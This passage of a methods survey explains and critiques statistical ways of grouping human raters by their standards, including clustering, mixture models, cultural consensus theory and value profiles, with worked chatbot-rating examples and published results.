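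Fu and Perry propose choosing the number of groups by *held-out prediction*. Applied to raters, their procedure sets aside some of the raters as a test set and divides the items into two parts, X and Y. It then takes four steps for each value of *k*:

1. Cluster the remaining raters by their scores on the Y items, and record each group's average score for each of those items.
2. Calculate how each of these groups scored the X items.
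3. Assign each test rater to the group whose X scores are closest to hers.
4. Predict her Y scores from that group's averages and measure the squared error.

The researcher rotates which raters and items she holds out, averages the errors, and chooses the *k* with the smallest average error, taking the smallest *k* if there is a tie. Unlike the silhouette, this method can return a single group. It also tests whether a rater's scores on one set of items help predict her scores on another.

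Fu and Perry prove that, without noise, the method finds the true number of groups if every group has members among both the test raters and the others, and every group's average scores differ from every other group's on both sets of items. If the six-rater example had more raters of each kind, the method would find four groups in the raw scores and two after standardisation. The raw scores would give four because A3 and B3 each represent a distinct pattern.

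The method can fail when scores on different items are strongly correlated across raters. Fu and Perry simulated data from a single group measured on two variables. The method correctly chose one group when the correlation between the variables was below 0.5, but chose two or more when it was above 0.5. Raters who differ only by degree could produce the same error. Suppose their preferences range evenly from caring only about accuracy to caring only about friendliness. A rater's score for one accurate but unfriendly answer then predicts her score for another, so dividing the raters into several groups improves the predictions, even though there are no gaps between them.

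Fu and Perry propose transforming the data to reduce the correlations before clustering. With raters, though, those correlations may be what the researcher wants to study. Successful held-out prediction is therefore good evidence that raters differ consistently, but weaker evidence that they form separate groups.

### Clustering by agreement in 40 datasets

*Beyond Majority Voting* applies the procedure unusually broadly, to 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. The raters had labelled short texts for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. The researchers wanted to train classifiers that reflect different perspectives without building a model for every rater. A model of one rater often has too little data to learn from. *Capturing perspectives of crowdsourced annotators in subjective learning tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) notes that this problem is worse in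 crowdsourced data, where many people contribute only a few labels.

For each pair of raters, the algorithm finds the texts both rated and calculates Cohen's kappa. If a text can have several labels, as with emotions, it instead uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels both raters chose divided by the number at least one chose. It subtracts either score from 1 to get a distance, then passes the table of distances to k-means. K-means needs coordinates to average raters, so software normally uses each rater's row of distances as coordinates. K-means therefore groups raters who agree and disagree with the same colleagues.

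Each group's label for a text is the majority label among its raters. An additional rater breaks ties, except in the emotion data, where the group keeps all the labels. The researchers train classifiers on the group labels in three ways. An *ensemble* has a separate model for each group. A *multi-label* model predicts all the groups' labels together, and a *multitask* model shares most of its network across groups but has a separate final layer for each. In all three, the final answer is the majority vote of the groups' predictions.

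The researchers clustered raters in only 15 of the 40 datasets. In the other 25, every rater had labelled every text, so they treated each rater as a separate group. The table averages the published scores over the 15 clustered datasets. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

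| Training labels | Ensemble | Multi-label | Multitask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater's own labels | 51.8 | 54.9 | 57.2 |
| Each group's labels | 61.4 | 65.0 | 64.1 |

A single model trained on the overall majority label averaged 52.7. Under each of the three approaches, training on groups beat training on individual raters in 11 of the 15 datasets. One of the largest gains was in Nigerian Pidgin sentiment analysis, which had 11 raters. The ensemble scored 24.0 there with individual raters and 51.4 with three groups. But on Tigrinya hate speech, the grouped ensemble did worse than the individual one, scoring 64.0 against 71.4.

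Some of the models without grouping seem to have learned nothing, so the comparison is less favourable to grouping than it looks. In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, 66% of the texts are neutral. A program that labelled every text neutral would have a macro-F1 of 26.5, the same as the majority-label model. The majority-label scores for Nigerian Pidgin sentiment and English hate speech are also within 0.2 points of what a program would get by always choosing the most common label. Without those three datasets, the grouped models' average lead over the majority-label model falls from between 9 and 12 points to between 4 and 6. The published tables are also inconsistent in places. One gives the majority-label score for Yorùbá sentiment as 51.9 and another as 21.9.

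Even a clear gain wouldn't show that the groups hold different standards, because the number of groups depends on the project's budget. The researchers set the number of groups to the smallest number of raters on any text, preferably an odd number to prevent tied votes. This gave five groups for Hausa emotion and three for everything else. If a team had paid for five labels per text instead of three, the same rule would have produced five groups from the same people. For Yorùbá sentiment, the method divided four raters into three groups, so one group had two raters and the others had one each.

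The researchers justify the rule by saying it ensures that at least one group covers each text, but any number of groups would do that, since every rater belongs to a group. Under the rule, a group can still miss most of the texts. In Nigerian Pidgin, two of the three groups labelled 9,736 and 8,208 of about 11,200 training texts, while the third labelled only 1,266.

The measure of success matters more. The researchers scored the final predictions against the majority vote of the original raters, so a classifier gets a perfect score by reproducing that vote, which hides any minority standard. Even if the method had perfectly isolated a small group of raters with a distinctive view of hate speech, that group's model would improve the score only when it helped predict the majority vote.

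Grouping raters can also raise the score even if they share no standard, because each model has more labels to learn from. The researchers note this advantage. One Pidgin rater had labelled 7,982 texts and another only 676, too few to train a good model. Groups chosen at random would also pool the labels of busy and occasional raters, but the study didn't test them. If random groups performed as well as the ones based on agreement, the gain would not come from shared perspectives.

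A smaller study of irony shows why better predictions can't confirm a grouping. Lo and Basile (2023), in *Hierarchical Clustering of Label-based Annotator Representations for Mining Perspectives*, clustered raters from their labels. Clustering by agreement between labels produced five groups, while clustering with kernel PCA, which compresses each rater's labels into a few numbers, produced four. Ensembles built on either set of groups beat the baseline. This supports their conclusion that clustering helped the classifier, but it doesn't show whether there were four perspectives, five, or some other number.

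### Sixty-one raters and 49 areas of worn teeth

In a dental study, researchers could check ratings against the correct answers, which isn't possible with these language datasets. *Identifying clusters of raters with a common notion* (Vach, Ganss and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed judgements from 23 scientists attending a congress on tooth decay, 18 university dentists and 20 dental students. Each had examined 49 areas on extracted teeth and decided whether acid and wear had exposed the dentine, the softer layer under the enamel. The raters received no diagnostic criteria. The original researchers later examined the teeth under a microscope and found exposed dentine in 44 of the 49 areas.

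Vach and colleagues built a dendrogram from the pairwise kappas, using average linkage, but only as a comparison. Their main method looked for sets of raters who agreed as a whole. For a given set, let *p*ₐ be the percentage who called area *a* exposed, let *p̄* be the average of these percentages, and let *N* be the number of areas. They calculated

*s*₄ = ((1/*N*) Σₐ (*p*ₐ − *p̄*)⁴)^(1/4),

which is large when the set is unanimous or nearly unanimous about many areas. Sixty-one raters form about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible sets, far too many to check. So the researchers started with pairs, added one rater at a time and kept the most promising sets.

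They found four groups, of 15, 5, 5 and 6 raters, and left the other 30 ungrouped, whereas k-means assigns every rater to a group. The group of 15 was unanimous on 25 of the 49 areas. It consisted of five students, five specialists in erosion or tooth decay and five other dentists, so sorting the raters by training would have missed it, much as sorting by occupation would have missed most of the differences in the 1961 essay study.

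The kappa dendrogram only partly matched these groups, placing some members of each group together and scattering the rest. Vach and colleagues conclude that a shared notion of exposed dentine involves more than high agreement between pairs. The mismatch could also mean that the groups depend on the method. The researchers warn that replacing one or two members of a group often gives almost the same *s*₄, and that it is hard to judge whether the agreement exceeds chance. A search through so many sets would find some that agree well even if nobody shared a notion.

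The microscope results provide some outside evidence. Vach and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the share of exposed areas and the share of unexposed areas that a rater identified correctly. The group of 15 averaged 0.90, compared with 0.76 for all 61 raters. Accurate raters tend to agree with one another, but accuracy doesn't fully explain the group. The 15 most accurate raters agreed less among themselves than any subgroup defined by sex, training, experience or specialisation. The accuracy figures are also imprecise because there were only five unexposed areas. A different answer on one of them changes a rater's accuracy by 0.1, about the same as the gap between the group of 15 and the next most accurate group, at 0.82.

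The least accurate of the four groups, with six members, followed the background colour of the tooth most closely. The correlation between colour and the share of the group that said "exposed" was 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 in the other groups. The six members called 47% of the areas exposed, compared with 72% in the group of 15. They may have relied on different signs, or set a higher threshold because they expected about half the areas to be unexposed.

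The 61 raters called between 12% and 90% of the areas exposed, and the search could separate people who ranked the areas similarly but drew the line in different places. To look for such raters, Vach and colleagues took pairs of areas where a rater had called only one exposed, and checked how often the group of 15 also favoured that one. Nearly 45% of the raters matched the group on more than 80% of these pairs, so its standard may have been much more common than its size suggests. They also tried latent class analysis, a kind of mixture model, but it mainly grouped the raters by how often they said "exposed".

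## What do statistical models of rater groups add?

Clustering by distance assigns a rater to a group without showing how certain the assignment is. It also works poorly for raters who have rated few items in common, and for raters who hold a group's standard but apply it carelessly. A statistical model can handle these problems better because it specifies how raters produce their scores.

In the simplest *mixture model*, each rater belongs to one of several unobserved groups, and each group has its own standard, which its members apply with occasional errors. The probability that a rater belongs to group *g* is then

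P(*g* | her scores) = π(*g*) ∏ⱼ P(*x*ⱼ | *g*) / Σₕ π(*h*) ∏ⱼ P(*x*ⱼ | *h*).

Here π(*g*) is the share of raters in group *g*, and P(*x*ⱼ | *g*) is the probability that a member of that group would give item *j* the score this rater gave it. The products include only the items she scored, so the formula still works when most ratings are missing.

Suppose half of all raters score the chatbot's eight answers for accuracy and half for friendliness. Each answer gets one of two scores, and every rater gives the wrong one 10% of the time. A new rater gives a 5 to answers 1 and 3. Both groups would probably give answer 1 a 5, so that score doesn't help. Answer 3 is accurate but unfriendly, and an accuracy rater is nine times as likely as a friendliness rater to give it a 5, so there is a 90% chance that she scores for accuracy. If she also gives answer 4 a 5, the chance rises to 98.8%. If she had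 scored only answers 1, 2, 7 and 8, the chance would have stayed at 50%, even if her scores had correlated perfectly with everyone else's.

The model can also estimate each rater's error rate. A rater who gives a 1 to answer 2, which is both accurate and friendly, has followed neither standard. That score suggests carelessness but doesn't indicate which group she belongs to, and it makes her other scores weaker evidence of her group. If her error rate were 30%, her 5s for answers 3 and 4 would imply only an 84% chance that she scores for accuracy.

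Researchers don't know the groups' standards in advance, so the software has to estimate them too. A common procedure, *expectation–maximisation*, starts with a guess at the standards and calculates each rater's probability of belonging to each group. It then re-estimates each group's standard, weighting each rater by her probability of belonging to it, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The results depend on the model's assumptions. A model that lets raters differ only in their errors will treat every difference in standards as an error.

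### One answer key

Anthropologists face a similar problem in interviews. An ethnographer might ask villagers which illnesses are contagious, without knowing the local answers or who knows them best. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both from the responses. Their approach is called *cultural consensus theory*.

For yes/no questions, suppose that person *i* knows a share *D*ᵢ of the answers and guesses the rest by tossing a coin. Two people give the same answer if both know it, and otherwise half the time, so the share of matching answers is

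*m*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/2,

which means that 2*m*ᵢⱼ − 1 = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ. If three people match on 86%, 77% and 74% of questions, the products are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, and the only positive values that fit are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The researcher then estimates the answer key by giving more weight to the people who know more.

This works only if every rater uses the same key. With three accuracy raters and two friendliness raters, A1 and B1 match on half of the eight answers, so the product of their competences is 0. The best single key is accuracy, which gives the A raters a competence of 1 and the B raters 0. A competence of 0 means guessing, but two guessers would match only about half the time, and B1 and B2 match every time. Researchers check for this misfit with factor analysis, and by convention they want the first factor to be at least three times as large as the second. Here the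 ratio is only 3 to 2, so the check would give a researcher reason to reject the single key.

Other models allow for more kinds of error. Dawid and Skene (1979), who studied errors in patient records, gave each rater a *confusion matrix*, which gives the probability that she will choose each label, for each possible true label. A rater who has labeled few items provides too little data to estimate her matrix reliably. *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2014) therefore assumes that raters fall into communities whose members have similar matrices. The fewer items a rater has labeled, the more her estimated matrix is pulled toward her community's average.

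The researchers tested the model on items from four datasets that had reference labels. The table gives the percentage of these items that each method labelled correctly.

| Task | Majority vote | Separate matrix for each rater | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between lists of search suggestions | 96.7 | 98.7 | 97.4 |
| Preferences between pages of search results | 64.6 | 72.0 | 71.1 |
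| Sentiment of tweets about the weather | 84.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Detecting adult content | 93.4 | 96.4 | 97.6 |

With all the labels, communities helped on two datasets and slightly hurt on the other two. They helped more when labels were scarce. The abstract gives an average gain of 8% in that case, but the largest gaps in the paper's results for the four datasets average 5.6%.

The communities reflected how readily people expressed an opinion. In the search-results data, 47% of raters nearly always preferred one page or the other, 34% nearly always reported no preference, and only 4% belonged to the most accurate community. A rater who reports no preference may just need a bigger difference before she calls one page better, but the model can only represent this as bias. Venanzi and colleagues also found that their communities closely matched the results of k-means. This is weak support,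 because they set k-means to find four groups and ran it on confusion matrices estimated from the same labels.

A model of this kind would be badly wrong about the five raters in the example. If the true label is accuracy, B1 and B2 give a 5 to half of the accurate answers and half of the inaccurate ones. Their confusion matrices would look the same if they had tossed coins, so the model would give their ratings no weight.

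### Several answer keys

*Cultural Consensus Theory for Multiple Consensus Truths* (Anders and Batchelder, 2012) extends cultural consensus theory to several answer keys. Each person belongs to one unobserved group, and each group has its own key. Competence now means knowing the key of one's own group, so B1 and B2 can be fully competent while using a different key from the A raters. Of the models in this section, this one comes closest to separating a rater's skill from the standard the rater applies.

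Later versions handle rating scales. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) modeled continuous ratings and allowed each person to shift, stretch or compress their ratings. The severe rater A3 could then share a key with A1. Anders and Batchelder (2015), in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case*, did the same for ordered categories such as stars, and describe the result as a form of clustering. Other researchers can fit such models with the software package CCTpack, which Anders, Alario and Batchelder present in *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*.

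These models assume that a person keeps to one key throughout. Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, instead let the groups form afresh on every task. They assumed that reliable raters tend to give answers that others share, and that a clear task produces a few large groups of answers while a confusing one produces many small groups. If *s*(*i*, *k*) is the size of the group that rater *i* joins on task *k*, then

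*s*(*i*, *k*) = λ(*i*)μ(*k*) + noise,

where λ(*i*) is the rater's reliability and μ(*k*) is the task's clarity.

The method estimates the size of each rater's group without assigning raters to groups. For each pair of raters, it converts the squared distance *D* between their answers into a probability that they are in the same group, 1/(1 + exp(*βD* + *β*₀)), with *β* and *β*₀ set for each task. Adding up a rater's probabilities gives the expected size of that rater's group. The method then finds the λ and μ values whose products best match the whole table of expected sizes.

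Tian and Zhu recruited 402 raters online for nine tasks. People picked out images containing sky, a building or a computer in three tasks, counted objects in four, and chose the six most beautiful of twelve images in two. They report that reliability and clarity explained 73% of the table of group sizes. However, a product of this kind nearly always fits a table of positive numbers fairly well. Random sizes spread evenly between zero and a maximum would score roughly 50% on the same measure.

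A separate test on new tasks is more persuasive. The researchers estimated each rater's reliability from the image-selection tasks alone, then compared the raters' answers on the counting tasks. In most comparisons, the counts varied less among the raters with the highest estimated reliability than among those with the lowest.

In another test, they used reliability to choose whose counts to trust:

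| Image | Correct count | Average of all raters | Ten most reliable raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-shaped drawings | 65 | 53.7 | 65 |
| People | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Animals | 8 | 9.9 | 8 |
| Apples in a tree | 27 | 22.9 | 26 |

Some of the people who got the drawings "wrong" had counted zero, presumably because they thought drawings of humans aren't humans. That is a different and arguably reasonable criterion. The method ranks them below the people who counted 65 because their group is smaller. Applied to the five raters of the chatbot's answers, it would make the accuracy raters 1.5 times as reliable as the friendliness raters, because there are three accuracy raters and only two friendliness raters. Although Tian and Zhu set out to protect legitimate minority views, their measure still penalises people for being in a minority.

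Clarity has a similar problem, because a low score can mean either that a task is hard or that it is a matter of taste. Counting apples has a correct answer, yet it had the lowest clarity score, 10.2, compared with 12.4 and 11.8 for choosing beautiful images. The method also requires every rater to do every task, which rules out most large datasets.

### Raters as directions

A key lists a group's answers without showing what the items have in common. Welinder, Branson and colleagues took a step towards criteria in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), where they modelled yes/no labels for images. Each image *i* is a point *x*ᵢ, whose coordinates represent properties that a rater might notice. Each rater *j* has a direction *w*ⱼ, which gives the weight she puts on each property, a threshold *τ*ⱼ and a noise level *σ*ⱼ. The probability that she answers yes is

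P(yes) = Φ((*w*ⱼ · *x*ᵢ − *τ*ⱼ) / *σ*ⱼ),

where *w*ⱼ · *x*ᵢ multiplies each coordinate by her weight for it and adds the results, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

The model describes each rater's criterion by a direction, her severity by a threshold and her carelessness by a noise level. Suppose raters judge whether chatbot answers are good, and an accurate but unfriendly answer is at (1, −1). An accuracy rater with direction (1, 0), threshold 0 and noise 0.5 says yes to it 98% of the time. A friendliness rater with direction (0, 1) and the same threshold and noise says yes 2% of the time. If the accuracy rater's threshold rises to 1.5, she says yes only 16% of the time, though her direction hasn't changed. If her threshold stays at 0 and her noise rises to 2, she says yes 69% of the time.

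To test the model, the researchers generated 200 images of imaginary creatures called greebles in two classes, one tending to be taller and greener and the other shorter and yellower. They told some raters that height distinguished the classes and others that colour did, and collected 20 labels per image. The directions the model fitted to the raters fell into two clusters that matched the instructions. Some of the colour raters had misread an ambiguous instruction and swapped the classes, and the model fitted the opposite direction to them.

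The model recovered two criteria from yes/no labels alone, but conditions were favourable because each rater had one simple criterion and the researchers knew which two properties to look for. Labels alone don't determine the axes, because rotating all the points and directions together leaves every *w* · *x* unchanged, much as in factor analysis. The axes therefore depend on the model's starting assumptions about where images and raters are likely to lie.

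The researchers then asked people whether they could see a duck in each of 240 photographs. The photographs showed two species of duck, Canada geese, grebes, or no clearly visible bird. The raters' directions and thresholds formed roughly three clusters. Raters in the first cluster separated ducks from everything else, those in the second counted grebes as ducks, and those in the third counted geese as well. The model labelled 75.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 68.3% for a majority vote. Always answering "no duck" would have been correct for 58.3%.

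Welinder and colleagues describe such clusters as "schools of thought", but two of these schools were wrong about which birds are ducks, and the same pattern of labels could come from people who disagree about what a word ought to mean. Welinder and colleagues identified the clusters by eye from a plot of the fitted raters, because the model has no groups and gives no probabilities of membership. The fit can also depend on where the software starts. When Tian and Zhu ran the model on their counting tasks, most starting points led to the correct count of 65 drawings, but some led to zero.

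In *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, Kovashka and Grauman looked for the different meanings, or "shades", that people attach to a word, instead of assuming that each image has one true label. For each of 12 words, including "open" and "formal" for shoes and "rustic" for scenes, an average of 195 people each labelled 50 images, covering about 20% of the possible person-image pairs. Everyone saw the same dictionary definition of the word. Kovashka and Grauman represented each rater by 50 numbers fitted to the labels, clustered the raters by those numbers, and trained an image classifier for each cluster.

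They scored each classifier against the labels of the individual people in the cluster. This is a better test of separate standards than the one in *Beyond Majority Voting*, which scored predictions against the overall majority. The table gives the percentage of labels predicted correctly, with averages over all 12 words.

| Classifier | "Open" | "Rustic" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 66.5 | 66.7 | 64.9 |
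| One per person, from her labels alone | 65.8 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| One per person, adapted from the general one | 71.6 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| One per shade | 74.6 | 67.4 | 68.3 |

Shades did best for every word, though for "rustic" and "fashionable" their lead over the adapted personal classifiers was well within the margin of error. People seem to differ considerably about what makes a shoe "open". One shade included shoes open at the heel, and another included sandals open at both ends.

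The raters had also explained some of their labels in writing, and the clustering didn't use these explanations. For most numbers of clusters, explanations from people in the same shade concentrated on fewer topics than explanations from groups formed by clustering the images. But the researchers didn't compare the shades with random groups of raters. The number of shades is also uncertain. The paper claims that the method can find a single shade for a word with one clear meaning, but the search considered only 2 to 15 shades, so it couldn't have found just one.

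### The same satisfaction, different stars

Two diners can enjoy a meal equally and give it different ratings because one of them saves five stars for exceptional restaurants. Linero, Bradley and Desai (2017), in *Multi-rubric Models for Ordinal Spatial Data with Application to Online Ratings Data*, built a model around this difference. User *u*'s satisfaction with restaurant *i* is

*Y*ᵢᵤ = *q*ᵢ + *α*ᵤ · *β*ᵢ + noise,

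where *q*ᵢ is the restaurant's general quality and *α*ᵤ · *β*ᵢ measures how well its features match the user's tastes. She gives *k* stars if *Y*ᵢᵤ falls between her personal cut-offs *θ*ᵤ,ₖ₋₁ and *θ*ᵤ,ₖ. The model groups users who have the same set of cut-offs.

The researchers call each set of cut-offs a "rubric", although it contains no criteria. Criteria affect the taste term, *α*ᵤ · *β*ᵢ. In the eight-answer example, A3 and B3 reward different properties but both give only 1s and 2s, so this model would put them in the same group. K-means on the raw scores also grouped them together, which is correct for finding cut-offs but not for finding criteria.

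Linero and colleagues fitted the model to Yelp reviews of restaurants around Phoenix from 2013 to 2016, using only reviewers who had rated at least ten restaurants. It predicted unseen ratings better than a model with one set of cut-offs for everybody. One group gave most restaurants five stars, while another gave five stars to only 8%. Such differences matter most for restaurants with few reviews. One restaurant averaged 3.75 stars from four reviews, mostly by people in the generous group, and the model rated it below average.

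The number of taste dimensions made little difference to the predictions. The researchers think this is because most users and restaurants had too few ratings to reveal tastes. A user's cut-offs show up in how often she gives each rating, while her tastes show up only in which restaurants she rates higher than other users do. Sparse data can therefore be enough to find groups that differ in severity but not groups that differ in criteria.

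The researchers simulated two groups of raters with known cut-offs. In one of the harder versions, the first group gave each number of stars 20% of the time, while the second gave one to five stars 16%, 21%, 26%, 21% and 16% of the time. The model still detected two groups and recovered both patterns, but it had much more difficulty working out which group each rater belonged to. So a model can provide strong evidence that groups exist even when it provides only weak evidence about which group a particular rater belongs to.

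Even so, the model can't separate a rater's standards from her choice of what to rate. Someone who gives only one or five stars might have cut-offs close together, or might review only the meals she loved or hated. The model can safely leave out missing ratings only if they are missing for reasons unrelated to what the rater would have said. Linero and colleagues acknowledge this and avoid claiming that their groups reflect different standards.

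### What researchers use now

These methods are now mostly background to work with neural networks. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works on disagreement in language data and sort the models into three families. The first, which includes the models of Dawid and Skene and of Welinder and colleagues, looks for one true label behind the disagreement. The second shares most of a network across raters but gives each her own output layer, which works poorly when raters contribute few labels. The third, which can handle thousands of raters with few labels each, represents every rater by a list of numbers called an *embedding*:

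P(*y*ᵢⱼ | *h*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ),

where *y*ᵢⱼ is rater *j*'s label for item *i*, *e*ⱼ is her embedding and *h*ᵢ is the item's.

This resembles the earlier models of points and directions, but a network calculates *h*ᵢ from the item's content, so the model can predict how a rater would label something that nobody has rated. Cultural consensus theory couldn't do this because its answer key covers only the questions that were asked. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, call the classic theory unworkable in modern applications partly because it can't generalise, but they keep the idea that incompatible groups can each have their own "ground truth". Mixtures of reward models apply a similar idea to preference datasets.

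Xu and Jurgens find that many current models use *partial pooling*, where a model bases its estimates for each rater partly on her own labels and partly on other raters'. Venanzi and colleagues' communities were an early example. Xu and Jurgens also find that few models represent ambiguity in the items or the task. A model that leaves out ambiguity may attribute the effects of a badly worded instruction to the raters.

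Some newer models estimate separate answers for groups that the researcher supplies. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces one that estimates how competent raters are and when they are spamming, and keeps a separate label for each subpopulation. The model assumes that each subpopulation has one correct label per item. If some raters judged accuracy and others judged friendliness, in the same proportions at every age, dividing them by age would just reproduce that mixture in each group. Xu and Jurgens caution that demographic groups don't reliably predict how individuals label, especially on less socially charged tasks.

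With embeddings, a researcher doesn't have to choose rater groups in advance, but still has to cluster the embeddings to find groups, much as Kovashka and Grauman clustered their raters' numbers in 2015. The embeddings also don't include descriptions of what each group rewards.

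## How do researchers work out which criterion a group applies?

Clustering can show that A1 and A2 agree, but not that they reward accuracy. In the 1961 essay study, the readers' comments helped the researchers name each school of thought. Most rating datasets have no comments, so researchers need another way to connect a group's scores to the content of the items. They can measure properties of the items and see which ones correlate with the scores, ask a language model to describe the raters, or train a model on texts and ratings together and interpret the clusters it produces.

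### Regressing scores on properties of the items

An easy first step is to read the items on which the groups differ most. The A raters score answers 3 and 4 four points higher than the B raters do, and answers 5 and 6 four points lower. A researcher who reads those four answers might guess that one group wants accuracy and the other friendliness. To check, she marks every answer 1 or 0 for each property and finds the weights that best fit each group's scores:

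score = *c* + *b*₁ × accuracy + *b*₂ × friendliness.

For the A raters, *c* is 1 and the weights are 4 and 0. For the B raters, the weights are 0 and 4.

This fails if accuracy and friendliness always occur together. Suppose the chatbot had written only answers 1, 2, 7 and 8. Any two weights that add up to 4, such as 0 and 4 or 7 and −3, would then fit the A raters' scores perfectly, and more answers of the same kind wouldn't narrow them down. The B raters would have given the same scores as the A raters, so nobody would have found two groups. Researchers would have the same trouble telling accuracy from length if the accurate answers were also the longest, although the two groups would still separate clearly.

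Properties more often overlap only partly. If two properties have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of each weight grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − *r*²). At a correlation of 0.5 the increase is only 15%, but at 0.9 the standard error more than doubles, and the researcher needs about five times as many items for the same precision.

Researchers often drop or merge overlapping properties. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) began with 327 linguistic features of texts. They kept those that correlated below 0.5 with all the others, clustered the rest, and chose one feature from each cluster. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), which explains the scores of an essay-marking model, instead averages the features in each cluster. Both approaches make the weights more stable, but neither shows which of several overlapping properties the scores depend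 on.

Maurer and colleagues applied their regression to datasets of harmful language, including the texts' features, the raters' traits, and *interactions* between them. An interaction between age and hateful words, for example, measures whether older raters give those words a different weight. A researcher could replace age with membership of a recovered group to test whether two groups weight a property differently. They also gave each rater a separate baseline, so that a rater's general severity would not be mistaken for a criterion.

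In one dataset, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness. No trait of the raters had a clear effect by itself. Seven effects passed the researchers' threshold, and five of them came from properties of the text. Another was an interaction with age, in which hateful words affected older raters' ratings more. The patterns varied considerably between datasets, so a criterion found in one may not apply in another.

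With so many possible effects, some will look real by chance. The largest model had 5,264 of them, and an ordinary test with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag about 526 even if none were real. Maurer and colleagues guarded against this with a method that shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero. But a real effect can still be misleading. Comments with more words for moral failings got lower offensiveness ratings, but the researchers read these comments and found that many were ironic or opposed a position on moral grounds, so the word count was probably standing in for something else.

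Sometimes a group has no criterion to identify. *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions* (2023) describes clusters of scorers by their bias towards each score and by features of the responses. The clusters differed mainly in how they used the scale, with one favouring the lowest score, another the highest, and another the middle.

A regression is also limited to the properties somebody thought to measure. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) has several language models propose properties independently, then merges proposals with the same meaning. Other researchers extract properties from whole preference datasets. These methods produce a longer list, but agreement among models about a property doesn't show that human raters reward it.

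### Describing raters in words

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead of a list of properties. This model, the *encoder*, takes some of a rater's judgements and generates a *value profile*, a list of values or beliefs that might explain them. A second model, the *decoder*, uses the profile to predict the rater's judgement of a new item. The researchers trained only the decoder and tested it on raters who were not in its training data.

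To form groups, they took 100 profiles as candidates and measured how badly each profile *v* predicted the known ratings of each rater *r*:

*L*(*r*, *v*) = −Σⱼ ln P(*x*(*r*, *j*) | item *j*, *v*).

For two groups, the algorithm looks for the two profiles that give the lowest total loss when each rater is matched with the profile that fits her ratings better. It replaces one profile at a time until no replacement lowers the loss. This resembles k-means, with written profiles as the centres. A new rater joins the group whose profile best predicts her known ratings.

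Raters don't need to have scored the same items, because the algorithm compares each rater with profiles instead of with other raters. Suppose A1 has scored only answer 3 and A2 only answer 5, so it is impossible to calculate a correlation between them. If an accuracy profile gives each of their scores a probability of 90% and a friendliness profile gives each 10%, both raters have a lower loss under accuracy (0.11) than under friendliness (2.30), so the algorithm puts them in the same group. This works only if the decoder can identify the accurate answers from their text.

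The table shows the percentage of ratings the decoder predicted correctly. The last column uses the single demographic question that gave the lowest loss.

| Dataset | No information about the rater | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups | Best demographic grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinion survey) | 52.0 | 59.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 59.2 (ideology) |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 71.8 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 71.6 (country) |
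| Hate speech | 70.5 | 70.1 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 71.4 (importance of religion) |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | 59.2 | 59.4 | 65.4 | 65.8 | none recorded |
| Habermas (UK opinions) | 24.8 | 24.3 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 24.6 (party) |
| PRISM (chatbot preferences) | 56.6 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 (study location) |

Grouping worked best on DICES and OpinionQA. Sorensen and colleagues compared the groups with a decoder given up to 16 or 32 of the rater's own ratings. On DICES, two groups preserved 60% of the information in those ratings, and eight preserved 93%. On OpinionQA, the figures were 56% and 77%, although the paper's text gives 51% for two groups.

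Two groups didn't help on hate speech or ValuePrism, and eight preserved only 46% of the information on hate speech and 23% on ValuePrism. ValuePrism is unusual because its "raters" are thousands of stated values, rights and duties rather than people, so a few groups could hardly represent them all. On Habermas, grouping didn't help at all. On PRISM, the apparent gain from two groups is weak evidence because it disappears with eight and the results have margins of error of up to about two points. Habermas and PRISM each have fewer than 10,000 ratings.

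The OpinionQA groups closely followed political ideology. One was mostly liberals and the other almost all conservatives, although the models had no data on the respondents' politics. On DICES, the four groups didn't correspond to any demographic category, and grouping raters by country didn't improve predictions.

The names are less convincing than the groups. The two DICES descriptions mainly contrast a high tolerance for offensive language with a strong reaction to it, which sounds more like a difference in severity than in criteria. In both, the rater also puts intent before impact, so that can't explain why the groups differ. The names are hard to check for the other datasets because the preprint's appendix prints the same descriptions for DICES, hate speech and Habermas. This is presumably a mistake, since descriptions of attitudes to toxic chat make little sense for Habermas, a survey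 of British opinion.

If raters explained their judgements, researchers can cluster the explanations instead. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) convert each written reason into numbers that represent its meaning, group these using k-means, and have a language model or an expert summarise each cluster. One summary describes a "care-centered, duty-based ethic grounded in compassion, solidarity, and stewardship". They suggest choosing the number of groups either by how well the model predicts new data or by inspecting the summaries. Inspection is riskier because it favours groups that are easy to describe, whether or not the descriptions are right.

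### Clustering judgements together with the text

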